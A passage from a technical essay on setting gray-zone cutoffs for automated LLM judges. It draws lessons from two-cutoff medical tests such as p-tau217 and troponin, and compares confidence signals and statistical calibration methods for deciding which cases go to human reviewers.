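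The gray zone also missed its target probabilities. Landsheer calculated that the probability of being a carrier was 90% after a positive result instead of 95%, and 7% after a negative result instead of 5%. Step 3 applies Bayes' theorem as if a single cutoff gave both the sensitivity and the specificity. With two cutoffs, fewer carriers score above the upper one and fewer non-carriers score below the lower one than the calculation assumes.

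The uncertain interval had the intended 60% sensitivity and specificity, but these figures describe only the women inside it. The method sets no limit on errors outside the interval. With any of the three methods, anyone who needs such a limit has to measure the error rate among decided cases directly.

### Two blood tests with two cutoffs

Palmqvist and colleagues measured p-tau217 in the blood of 1,767 patients with cognitive symptoms. They set one cutoff at 95% sensitivity and another at 95% specificity in one Swedish clinic, then applied both to four other groups of patients. Between 12% and 17% of results were intermediate, meaning they fell between the two cutoffs. For the remaining results, the test was right 92% to 94% of the time, judged mostly against spinal fluid, compared with 85% to 91% when a single cutoff was used.

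In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a Roche blood test for Alzheimer's disease that measures p-tau217 and has two cutoffs. Meglio (2026) reports that patients with an intermediate result, between the two cutoffs, should have further tests to confirm whether they have amyloid, the protein deposits typical of the disease. Meglio also reports that 15% to 20% of results from such tests are usually indeterminate.

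That share depends heavily on how strict the cutoffs are. *Clinical performance of the fully automated Lumipulse plasma p‐tau217 assay* tried three settings on the same 148 people:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Intermediate results | Errors outside the zone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 15 |
| 95% | 45 | 8 |
| 97.5% | 63 | 5 |

If everyone with an intermediate result has a lumbar puncture, going from 90% to 95% adds 20 punctures and prevents 7 errors, or about 3 extra punctures per error prevented. Going from 95% to 97.5% takes 6 extra punctures per error prevented.

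Some patients are also much more likely than others to get an intermediate result. *Age‐related increase in plasma p‐tau217 in amyloid‐beta–negative cognitively unimpaired individuals* found that 13.1% of people with neither symptoms nor amyloid had intermediate results, compared with 32.5% of those aged 80 to 85.

How much a doctor can trust a negative result depends on who takes the test. Hibar, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Elecsys pTau217 plasma immunoassay detection of amyloid pathology in clinical cohorts*, used the same rule-out cutoff for two groups. A negative result was right 92.5% of the time among people with cognitive impairment, 73% of whom had amyloid, and 98.6% of the time among people without impairment, 14% of whom had amyloid. It was right more often in the unimpaired group even though the test's sensitivity was lower there.

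Emergency departments use two cutoffs for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A European rule has them measure it when a patient with chest pain arrives and again an hour later. *Comprehensive validation of early diagnostic algorithms for myocardial infarction* tested the rule on 407 patients. It ruled out a heart attack in 45.7% of them, without missing any, and ruled one in for 14.3%. The remaining 40% stayed under observation. Only 26 of the 58 patients ruled in had the type of heart attack being studied, so the rule was much more reliable for ruling out heart attacks than for ruling them in.

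In other groups of patients, the share under observation ranged from 22.4% to 37.1%, according to *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction*. Within a year, 8.1% of the observed patients had died or had a serious heart problem, close to the 10% among patients ruled in. Hospitals repeat the blood test at three hours, according to Ruangsomboon, Mekavuthikul and colleagues (2018) in *The feasibility of the 1-h high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T algorithm*. Some patients also need scans of the heart or its arteries, according to *An Algorithmic Approach Is Superior to the 99th Percentile Upper Reference Limits*. In that study, which used a slightly slower version of the rule, 18 of the 176 observed patients were having a heart attack.

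### A test with a gray zone that reports only yes or no

Ghosal and colleagues, who work for EsoGuard's maker and its parent company, measured a gray zone around the cutoff for each gene and then decided not to report it. Of 2,617 samples from ordinary use, 12.2% were in the zone for VIM and 1.3% in the zone for CCNA1. The paper emphasizes the 1.7% of samples in both zones as evidence that a yes-or-no result suits nearly everyone. Samples in both zones can't outnumber all the samples in the CCNA1 zone, so the three groups must be separate, and about 15% of samples were in at least one zone.

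Among the 30 samples that fell in the zones and came from patients who also had an endoscopy, the test was right for only 17 (57%). Of the 13 errors, 12 were false positives and one was a missed case.

The company has a better argument for leaving out the indeterminate category. A patient with a positive result goes on to have an endoscopy, and a doctor would use the same procedure to settle an indeterminate result. If both results lead to the same next step, separating them changes nothing for the patient. Similarly, if every case that an automated judge fails goes to a person anyway, only the lower cutoff matters.

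### Leaving indeterminate results out of the accuracy

A test looks more accurate when its makers leave out indeterminate results. *Performance characteristics of Fungitell STAT™* (D'Ordine, Garcia et al., 2020) compared a rapid test for fungal infections with the same company's older test on 488 samples. The new test agreed with 99% of the old test's positives when indeterminate results were excluded, and with 74% when they were counted as disagreements.

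The lower figure slightly understates the new test's performance, since it counts against it 17 samples that were also indeterminate on the old one. Of the 143 samples that were clearly positive on the old test, the new one called 118 positive (83%), 24 indeterminate and one negative. A doctor who sees only the 99% figure would not expect one in six of these patients to get an indeterminate result.

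Published studies often make this hard to check. Landsheer cites a review of 120 studies of a CT scan of the heart's arteries. In 109 of them, some scans had no usable result, but only 26 gave enough detail for a table with a separate row for those scans. These 26 handled the unusable scans in different ways, leaving them out or counting them as positive, negative or errors.

A judge's error rate on accepted cases inherently has this weakness. With the same judge, the chatbot company's wide zone produced half the error rate of the narrow one. Anyone comparing two judges by their error rates therefore also needs to know their coverage and how many of the escalated cases were faulty.

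### When repeating a test helps

Running EsoGuard three times makes sense because its readings vary from run to run. Repeating a p-tau217 test would do little for the patient with kidney disease, whose level really is high, so doctors order a different test for such patients, such as a brain scan or a lumbar puncture.

Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of intermediate results by measuring other markers in the same blood sample. *Multi‐Marker Approach to Reducing the Intermediate Range* began with a p-tau217 test that gave 32.9% of patients an intermediate result, then used three more markers to reclassify them. Palmqvist and colleagues found that the ratio of p-tau217 to an amyloid protein cut intermediate results from 15–16% to 7–10%. But in primary care, the ratio was less accurate than p-tau217 alone outside the intermediate range, so some of the patients it moved out of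 that range got wrong results.

When hospitals repeat a troponin test on the same patient, the later sample contains new information because troponin keeps rising as a heart attack develops, as *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* explains. An essay or a chatbot's answer doesn't change between readings, so a second reading doesn't add this kind of information.

A team can find out which problem its judge has by running it several times on a sample of gray-zone cases. If the scores cross a cutoff from run to run, averaging a few runs may settle many of the cases. If the scores stay in the middle, more runs won't help, and the cases need a person who can look up information the judge lacks.

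### Using the three methods for an automated judge

The chatbot company could apply each method to its 10,000 daily answers, 224 of which are faulty. For the gray zone, suppose it wants faulty answers to make up at least 90% of those it fails automatically and at most 1% of those it passes automatically.

| | Reviews a day | Passed automatically | Failed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-graph method at 95% | 9,700 | 0 | 300, of which 166 are sound |
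| Gray zone at 90% and 1% | 260 | 9,700, of which 90 are faulty | 40, of which 2 are sound |
| Uncertain interval | 1,200 | 8,000, of which 16 are faulty | 800, of which 616 are sound |

The two-graph method can't pass any answers automatically, because even the safest group, the 8,000 answers scored 0.002, contains 7% of all the faulty answers, and the method allows only 5% of them to pass. It also fails more sound answers than faulty ones, because even a small percentage of the 9,776 sound answers is a large number.

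The uncertain interval sends reviewers the wrong set of answers. It selects those scored 0.02 because that score is about equally common among faulty answers (11%) and sound ones (12%), but 98% of the answers with that score are sound. It then fails every answer with a higher score. Because faults are so rare, a cutoff at the score equally common in both groups treats one false pass as being as bad as about 44 false fails, a ratio nobody at the company chose.

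Neither method takes into account how common the disease is. This matters less in a specialist clinic, where doctors have selected the patients and around half may be sick. In Palmqvist and colleagues' five groups, between 45% and 71% had Alzheimer's pathology. Many automated judges check for much rarer faults, so Coste and Pouchot's method suits them best of the three. It is also easy to apply because a calibrated score already gives the probability that a case is faulty.

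The company still has to choose the two probabilities, and 90% and 1% sound stricter than they are. They produce the narrow zone from the first section, which costs more than having no reviewers, given the error costs and fallible reviewers of the previous section. Limits of 40% and 0.3% would give the cheapest zone, with 1,700 reviews, but few people would choose them without first working out the costs.

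Medical tests also have a better follow-up than automated judges do. A patient with an intermediate p-tau217 result can have a brain scan or a lumbar puncture, and researchers treat those results as the truth when they measure the blood test's accuracy. An automated judge's uncertain cases usually go to a person who reads the same text and may miss the same faults.

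## Choosing the signal that marks a case as uncertain

In the running example, the chatbot company's judge gives every answer a calibrated probability of a fault. Most real judges return only a verdict, so a team has to find another way to measure the judge's uncertainty.

| Signal | How to compute it | Judge calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | Read off the probability the model gave to the verdict it chose | 1 |
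| Stated confidence | Ask the judge for a number from 0 to 100 along with its verdict | 1 |
| Agreement over repeated runs | Ask several times and count how often the most common verdict comes up | Often 5 |
| Agreement over both orders | Compare two answers twice, swapping their order, and average the results | 2 |
| Simulated annotators | Show the judge past decisions by different people and average the results | Often 5 |
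| Panel agreement | Ask several different models and count how many agree | 1 per model |

According to *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), the usual uncertainty signals are often biased, unstable, overconfident or expensive. The severity of these problems depends on the model and the task.

### Signals from a single call

A language model gives a probability to each word it might write next, so the probability of the word "pass" or "fail" can serve as its confidence. The model already computes this number, but many companies no longer reveal it. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never revealed it, Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return it only in some configurations.

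A verdict's probability can also be useless when it is available. In *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict in a fixed format. On three public benchmarks, at least 99% of the verdicts had a probability above 0.999, and the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was between 0.37 and 0.52. A likely reason is that the reasoning has already settled the verdict, so the verdict's probability is close to 1 even when the reasoning is bad. With three open Qwen models, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. But on the checks that the job site Indeed runs on its own generated text, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict probabilities had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.995, depending on the check.

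Qi and colleagues instead look for contradictions in the judge's reasoning. They measure how many steps support the final verdict, how evenly the individual claims split, and how many of the judge's quotations appear in the source. A simple regression, fitted on labeled cases, turns these measures into a confidence score without any extra calls. The score's AUROC on the same three benchmarks was 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91. The method works best for checking facts against a document. On a check for overpromising, where the reasoning has less structure, the AUROC fell to 0.46.

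Stated confidence can be collected from any model, but it has a poor record. Burleigh's Gemini model, for instance, used only three values. Hsiao tried to improve stated confidence by adding to the prompt a warning that the judge has been overconfident and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before choosing one. On 2,700 fact-checking cases, these additions reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) for all ten models tested. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the error fell from 9.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The warning produced nearly all of this improvement. Scores also spread over more of the scale.

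The longer prompt lowered the older models' accuracy by 1.8 points on average and raised the newer models' accuracy by 0.7, so a team that changes models should test its prompt again. As the first section showed, better calibration alone doesn't make a score useful for escalation.

### Simulated annotators and other repeated runs

A team would learn very little by asking JEV, the commercial judge from the first section, the same question again. JEV changed none of its verdicts when Li and colleagues repeated 96 requests, but rewording the rubric changed 4 of 48 verdicts.

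Swapping the order is more informative when a judge compares two answers. Let p₁ be the probability it gives to answer A being better when A comes first, and p₂ the same probability when A comes second. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, average the two into p̄ and measure uncertainty by the entropy

−[p̄ log p̄ + (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)],

which is highest when p̄ is 0.5. Suppose a judge always gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever answer comes first. Each run looks confident, but p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.05, so p̄ is 0.5 and the case goes to a person. This signal has no use when the judge sees only one answer, as in the chatbot example.

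Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced simulated annotators, which later work uses as a baseline. They took five example decisions from each of five human annotators and ran the judge five times, each time with one person's examples in the prompt. The confidence is the highest average probability that any verdict gets:

confidence = max over verdicts y of (1/5) × Σⱼ P(y | case, examples from annotator j).

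If the five runs favor different verdicts, the average is low. Jung and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of chat replies and pairs of summaries.

| Signal | Chat: calibration error | Chat: AUROC | Summaries: calibration error | Summaries: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |
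| Same method, random decisions in the examples | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |

The last row is a control in which coin flips replaced the annotators' decisions. It still produced 85% of the improvement in calibration error over label probabilities on chat replies, and 75% on summaries. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging over varied prompts, not from imitating particular people. Badshah and colleagues report that swapping the order ranks verdicts better than simulated annotators, with two calls instead of five, though they compared the two methods only on two small models.

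*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to produce the confidence score. The network takes as input the judge's probabilities under many sets of examples, and training penalizes it for scoring a verdict that people disagreed with above one they agreed with. With Llama3-70B as the judge, simulated annotators had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.74 on four data sets, and the trained score had 0.68 to 0.79.

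The method needs about 3,000 training examples per data set and many more calls, because it uses every possible subset of each annotator's five examples, which makes 155 runs per case. Those runs would cost less than a cent at JEV's prices, which adds little to the cost of a human review, but about $1.90 at GPT-6's prices, which could be more than the review itself.

Measuring disagreement within a panel of different models takes one call per model. It misses any mistake the models share, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine may have only about two independent votes. Greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgments, either. When researchers in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with human annotators than before.

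### How JEV's confidence did on different tasks

Li and colleagues compared JEV with 14 language models and two reward models, which are trained to score responses. The language models had to return a probability for each label, with no explanation. The main tasks were 1,500 ordinary pairs of responses from RewardBench, 350 harder pairs from JudgeBench, and 3,000 short answers from HaluEval to check against evidence. Smaller tests covered writing style, formatting instructions and longer prose.

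| Task | AUROC of JEV's confidence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs (RewardBench) | 0.88 |
| Hard pairs in knowledge, logic, math and code (JudgeBench) | 0.73 |
| Short answers checked against evidence (HaluEval) | 0.83 |
| Pairs written in the same style | 0.84 |
| Pairs in which the worse answer is more elaborately written | 0.76 |
| Pairs testing formatting instructions | 0.57 |
| Free-form prose with no reference text | 0.498 |

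No threshold helps on the last task, the free-form responses from the first section.

GPT-6 had to state its probabilities in words, but they ranked its verdicts at least as well as JEV's probabilities ranked JEV's verdicts. When both judged each item once, GPT-6's AUROC on the three main tasks was 0.89, 0.91 and 0.83, compared with 0.88, 0.75 and 0.83 for JEV. The old advice to avoid stated confidence doesn't seem to apply to the newest models.

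A team also needs to know how many errors have a confidence above the cutoff, where no reviewer will see them, and AUROC doesn't measure this. With a threshold of 0.9, these made up 21% of JEV's errors on ordinary pairs and 12% on hard ones. The shares were 41% and 25% for GPT-6, and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Escalation at that threshold could therefore fix at most a third of Gemini's errors on hard pairs. GPT-6 had a larger share of its errors above the threshold than JEV did, but it made fewer errors overall. On hard pairs, 2.0% of its verdicts above the threshold were wrong, compared with 6.5% of JEV's.

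Swapping the order of the two answers changed JEV's verdict on 3.7% of ordinary pairs and 11.1% of hard ones. In 92 of these 95 flips, JEV's confidence before the swap was below 0.9, so the threshold would have escalated them anyway. Averaging the results from both orders therefore left JEV's AUROC at about 0.86. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a confidence of 0.9 or more in over half of its flips, and averaging raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91. A second call with the answers swapped is worth making if the judge tends to flip while confident.

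Elaborate writing is a more serious problem because it makes JEV confident in wrong verdicts. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was more elaborate, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would remove most of these errors, but JEV would have to escalate 76% of such pairs.

### When higher confidence doesn't mean fewer errors

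Raising a cutoff sends one more band of cases to people. This makes the remaining verdicts more accurate only if the judge was less accurate in that band than above it. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of cases with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 and on 90% of cases above 0.9, with the same number of cases in each band. Raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the accuracy of its accepted verdicts from 92.5% to 90% and sends reviewers the cases the judge was more likely to get right.

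In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that accuracy never falls as the cutoff rises if and only if there is no such inversion anywhere on the scale. Doku studied systems that rank things, such as film recommendations, and found that how well a confidence signal works depends on the cause of the uncertainty. The number of past ratings is a good signal when data is missing, as with a new user. It fails when people's tastes have changed, because a long record of old ratings still produces high confidence. On film ratings split by date, this signal produced as many inversions as escalating at random. Signals based on disagreement between models or on how recent the data were did better, but some inversions remained.

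A chatbot judge could have the same trouble with a drug guideline that changed last month. It may have seen the old advice thousands of times and be highly confident in it, so the company would do better to escalate every answer about a recently changed guideline, whatever its score.

Inversions also become more common as a judge chooses among more answers. The probabilities of all the answers add up to 1, so with 20 candidates even a clear favorite may get a low probability. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 confidence thresholds in pairs and counted how often the higher one gave lower agreement with people. With Qwen2.5-72B judging summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with 5 candidates, 24% with 10 and 34% with 20, against about 50% for a useless signal.

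To fix this, they first narrow the candidates to a shortlist long enough to contain the answer people prefer in, say, 90% of cases. They then measure confidence as the favorite's lead over the runner-up on the shortlist. This reduced the share of inversions to 2% or less for the same judge, even with 20 candidates.

Confidence can't reveal that a judge is applying the wrong standard to every case. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had JEV and three language models grade essays by English learners on a five-level scale. Human graders chose one of the top two levels in 36% of their ratings, while none of these judges did so in more than about 4%. JEV matched the human level only 13% of the time, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, about chance level. Escalating its least confident grades would leave the rest just as harsh. The team should correct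 the scale or the rubric before it sets any cutoff.

### Cases on which people disagree

A case can also be uncertain because competent people disagree about it, rather than because the judge might be wrong and a person would know better. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at JEV's 72 most confident errors on tasks with several human raters. In 62 of them, the raters had disagreed among themselves, so the judge was marked wrong for differing from an average of conflicting opinions.

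Suppose that 60% of qualified reviewers would fail an answer and 40% would pass it. Two reviewers chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time. A single reviewer will match the majority view only 60% of the time, and a majority vote of five reviewers will match it 68% of the time, at five times the cost. Reviewers' error rates on these cases are so high that, under the cost formulas, there may be no gray zone worth having.

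In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, one rater matched the rounded average of the others on 51% to 73% of ratings across six data sets. On long answers to questions from Reddit, a single rater matched the others 55% of the time, while JEV matched the human average 69% of the time. Replacing JEV's verdict with one person's would probably have lowered the measured accuracy. JEV's figure isn't proof of good judgment, though, because a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer reached 68%.

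When reviewers disagree about a case, escalating it can still produce a decision that someone is accountable for, and a record of how they split is useful to whoever writes the rules. But escalation can't find a correct answer that reviewers don't share. If they disagree about whether a chatbot may joke about illness, sending them more of these jokes will produce more inconsistent verdicts. The company needs to decide the question once and put the answer in the rubric.

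Judges often disagree because they weigh a response's attributes differently. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared pairs of responses. On the 21 pairs where they disagreed about the winner, their overall agreement was 57.6%, but their agreement on individual attributes was 92.8%. A rule about which attributes take priority could settle many such cases, but not all. When automated judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. When judges disagree about accuracy, a reviewer can look up the facts.

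The signal affects which kinds of cases reach reviewers. Jung and colleagues found that simulated annotators tended to hold back cases that people also considered subjective. That is reasonable for a signal meant to predict agreement with people, but it could send reviewers many cases they can't settle.

### A test for telling them apart

The company can draw 100 cases at random from the gray zone and 100 from outside it. Two reviewers then decide each case separately, without seeing the judge's verdict. When they disagree, they get more time and any reference material they need, then decide again separately.

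- If they agreed from the start, a person knows the answer and escalation is worthwhile.
- If they agree only after looking something up, escalation works as long as reviewers have the time and sources to do so.
- If they still disagree, the case should go to the people who write the rubric.

The cases from outside the gray zone show how often reviewers disagree about ordinary work. The Texas short-answer data from the first section allow a rough version of this comparison. In the low-confidence sample, agreement between the engine and a human fell much more than agreement between two humans did. Low confidence therefore marked many answers that people could score more consistently than the engine could, along with some that people also found hard.

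A stronger model is a poor substitute for a second human reviewer. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-5.5 regraded 40 proofs on which three judges had disagreed with a human grader. It agreed with the judges on 18 and the human on 22, but that doesn't show whether people would have disagreed too. Many of the disputes had a simpler cause, which was that the judges and the human used different scales. Of the 45 proofs that the judges passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5, while the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A team should check that everyone is using the same scale before counting disagreements.

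### Accepting or rejecting a signal

The company can test a signal on labeled cases from its own workload, keeping them separate from the calibration set it will use to choose the cutoffs.

1. **Count the distinct values.** Reject a signal that gives nearly every case the same score.
2. **Measure the AUROC separately for each kind of case.** Reject the signal for any kind where the margin of error includes 0.5. With 50 wrong verdicts among 500, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of about 0.08 either way. With 10 among 100, the margin is about 0.18.
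3. **Check accuracy in each band of confidence.** If it clearly falls as confidence rises, look for a cause such as outdated information or too many candidates.
4. **Read the confident errors.** Some will be mistakes in the labels. Li and colleagues had a person recheck 26 short answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently got wrong, and in 24 of them the evidence didn't support the label. If the remaining confident errors would cost more than the company can accept, reject the signal.
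5. **Try to mislead the judge.** Rewrite some wrong answers in a more elaborate style, and swap the order if the judge compares answers.
6. **Compare with the cheapest signal that passed.** Pay for extra calls only if they catch more errors with the same number of reviews.
7. **Run the two-reviewer test on the cases it would escalate.** If reviewers still disagree on most of them, fix the rubric and start again.

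If no signal passes the test for some kind of case, the judge shouldn't decide those cases alone. The company can send them all to people, or give the judge what it lacks, such as a reference text, and repeat the test.

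## Calibrating the cutoffs on labeled cases

Li and colleagues calculated what share of JEV's verdicts would have to go to GPT-6 to keep the two judges' combined accuracy within half a percentage point of GPT-6's own. The share was zero for ordinary pairs of responses, 11% for short answers checked against evidence, and 90% for hard pairs. Because this share varies so much by task, a team has to find its cutoffs on labeled cases from its own workload, called the calibration set.

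If the team has set a limit on the accepted-case error rate, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the rules before drawing any cases. *Available Guardrails* (2026) lists four things to settle in advance: the score, the groups of cases that will get their own guarantee, the order in which to try the thresholds, and the workload the guarantee covers.
2. Draw cases at random from that workload, leaving out any that helped to train or choose the signal.
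3. Have people label the cases without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Sort the cases by the judge's confidence. For each threshold, count the cases the judge would settle and how many of those it gets wrong.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold. Start with the strictest threshold, move toward more lenient ones, and stop before the first one whose bound is above the limit.

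### An upper bound on the error rate

Suppose that at some threshold the judge settles 200 of the labeled cases and gets 6 wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but another 200 cases might easily contain 3 errors or 10. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the highest true error rate that would still give a 5% chance of 6 or fewer errors. Here it is 5.8%, nearly twice the observed rate.

*Learn then Test* (2021) uses the same exact binomial calculation for classifiers that can decline to answer. For w errors among m settled cases, and a chance δ of being wrong about the bound, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* gives the formula as

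upper bound = BetaInv(1 − δ; w + 1, m − w).

BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution, which most spreadsheets include. For 6 errors in 200, the inputs are 0.95, 7 and 194.

Certifying a low error rate takes many labeled cases. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's error rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 labeled cases with no errors, 473 with one error, or 628 with two. A judge whose true error rate is 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases, so it makes sense to plan for more.

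Setting a separate limit for each group multiplies the number of labels needed. With 20 topics, a 1% limit on each requires at least 5,980 labels, or about 12,000 if the team wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold at once.

*SIFT* (2026) points out that an approximation based on the bell curve gives no guarantee for a finite sample. When no errors are observed, the usual version gives an upper bound of 0% on the error rate, even after only 20 cases.

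### Calibrating the chatbot judge

Suppose the chatbot company labels 1,000 random answers and wants the judge to be wrong on at most 1% of the answers it decides without a human. When the answers are ranked by confidence, those scored 0.95 come before those scored 0.10, because the judge's confidence in its verdict is 95% for the first group and 90% for the second.

| Answers the judge settles | Labeled answers | Wrong verdicts | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
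|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.002 | 800 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.78% |
| Also those scored 0.02 | 920 | 4 | 0.43% | 0.99% |
| Also those scored 0.95 | 924 | 4 | 0.43% | 0.99% |
| Also those scored 0.10 | 974 | 9 | 0.92% | 1.6% |
| Also those scored 0.30 | 994 | 15 | 1.5% | 2.3% |

If the company used the observed rate, it would also let the judge settle the answers scored 0.10, which gives the narrow gray zone and 260 reviews a day. If it used the upper bound, it would send those answers to human reviewers, which gives the wide zone and 760 reviews a day.

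The narrow zone's true error rate is 0.94%, which meets the 1% limit. The company does 500 extra reviews a day because it can't establish that with 1,000 labels. Since 0.94% is so close to 1%, it would need more than 80,000 labels for an even chance of certifying the narrow zone.

### Why picking the best-looking threshold fails

A simpler rule is to take the most lenient threshold whose observed error rate is under the limit. But if a threshold's true error rate is exactly at the limit, its observed rate will fall below the limit in about half of all samples. Searching through many thresholds makes this worse, because some will look good by luck and the rule tends to pick those.

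Even when a team uses an upper bound instead of the observed rate, trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes when it shouldn't. Suppose a team tries 20 thresholds that are all too lenient, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The real figure is lower because the thresholds share most of their cases, but it can still be well above 5%. *SIFT* handles this by dividing the 5% among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, certifying a 1% error rate takes 597 cases without an error instead of 299.

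Fixed-sequence testing, the method in step 5, avoids that penalty. The search can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds follow. Rava and Gang (2026) note in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* that the order has to be independent of the calibration labels. The first threshold also has to let through enough labeled cases. With only 10, the upper bound on the error rate is 26% even if the judge makes no errors, so the search stops at the first threshold.

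Jung and colleagues applied this method to language-model judges in 2024. They used 500 labeled pairs of summaries to choose thresholds, aiming for 90% agreement with the human majority on the cases the judges settled. They repeated this on 1,000 random splits of the data, and the method was supposed to meet the target in at least 90% of them.

| Method | Judge | Runs that met the target | Coverage |
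|---|---|---|---|
| Settle everything | GPT-4 | 0% | 100% |
| Accept confidence of 0.9 or more | GPT-4 | 42.0% | 89.6% |
| Best observed agreement | GPT-4 | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Upper bound with fixed-sequence testing | Three models in turn | 90.8% | 55.7% |

Coverage is only two points lower with the guarantee, but the last two rows use different judges. The final method tried Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 first and used GPT-4 only when neither was confident enough, so the comparison doesn't show how much the guarantee would have reduced coverage with GPT-4 alone. All three models are long out of date, but the statistical problem with the observed rate is the same for any judge.

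The method did worse when Jin and colleagues tested it with newer open models and a target of 85% agreement. With one set of three judges, it met the target in about 90% of runs on two data sets, but in 73.6% on a third and 46.9% on a fourth. With another set of judges, the figures ranged from 37.0% to 74.0%. They attribute these results to confidence scores that don't consistently rise with accuracy. Their own trained score did better, though it met the target in only 51.6% of runs on the hardest data set.

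I doubt this is the whole explanation. An uneven score can make fixed-sequence testing stop too early, but it doesn't make the first bad threshold more likely to pass. The trouble may come from combining three judges' thresholds, or from scoring each run on a limited number of test cases. Whatever the cause, a team should check its chosen threshold on a second set of labeled cases.

Guarantees also weaken when a procedure has several steps. Li, Zhou and colleagues first calibrate their shortlist and then a threshold for choosing from it. If each step has a 90% guarantee, the combined guarantee is 81%.

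### Thresholds for the JEV judge

Li and colleagues tested how well a threshold chosen on a small labeled set works on new cases. Their rule allows a loss of at most two percentage points against the stronger model, and they applied it to 96 labeled pairs, 64 ordinary and 32 hard.

With GPT-6 as the stronger model, the rule gave a threshold of 0.9, which was fixed before the results on new data were examined. JEV escalated 31.5% of the 1,610 new pairs. The combined system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

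With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, the same rule gave a threshold of 0.7. The combined system gained 0.82 points on ordinary pairs but lost 4.81 points on hard ones, more than twice the tolerance. Ordinary pairs made up two thirds of the labels, so a threshold that was too lenient for hard pairs could still seem acceptable on average.

This was not just bad luck. When Li and colleagues repeatedly drew new labeled sets and chose a threshold for GPT-6, the rule lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, however many labels it had. They then tried a stricter rule. For each labeled pair, let d be 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only the stronger model is right, and 0 otherwise. With n pairs, an average of d̄ and a standard deviation of s, the stricter rule requires

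d̄ − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02.

With 96 labels, this cut the failure rate to about 5%. Choosing separate thresholds for ordinary and hard pairs cut it to 0.6%.

The stricter rule still relies on the bell-curve approximation. If the two systems are right on exactly the same labeled pairs, s is zero and the threshold passes even with 10 labels. An exact bound would be more demanding, since 100 pairs without a single loss are still compatible with a true loss of almost 3 points. The low failure rates are good evidence about these benchmarks, but they don't guarantee similar results on other workloads.

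Li and colleagues also ran the stricter rule live on two new workloads where JEV was weak. With 100 labels for each workload, the rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. On 570 new pairs, the combined system was 90.2% accurate, the same as GPT-6, while JEV alone would have been 76.1% accurate. But JEV escalated 74% of the pairs, so the system cost only a quarter less than GPT-6 alone. The old threshold of 0.9 would have escalated 60% and lowered accuracy by half a point.

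Calibration was useful here because it showed that JEV should settle very few cases itself. Escalating the rest is practical when the next judge is another model, but for the chatbot company, escalating 74% of answers would mean 7,400 human reviews a day.

### Searching the web before escalating

A judge that is uncertain because it lacks a fact may be able to look that fact up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026), a judge first uses its own knowledge to check an answer to a factual question. If it isn't confident enough, it reads three web search results and judges the answer again. If it is still uncertain, it gives no verdict. Each attempt has its own threshold, and the method picks the pair that settles the most cases while keeping the Clopper-Pearson bound under the limit.

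The researchers tested this on four sets of 2,000 questions, using half of each set for calibration. The table shows coverage with a 20% limit on errors when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged its own answers.

| Question set | Own knowledge only | With search | With search, corrected for the number of pairs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
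| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

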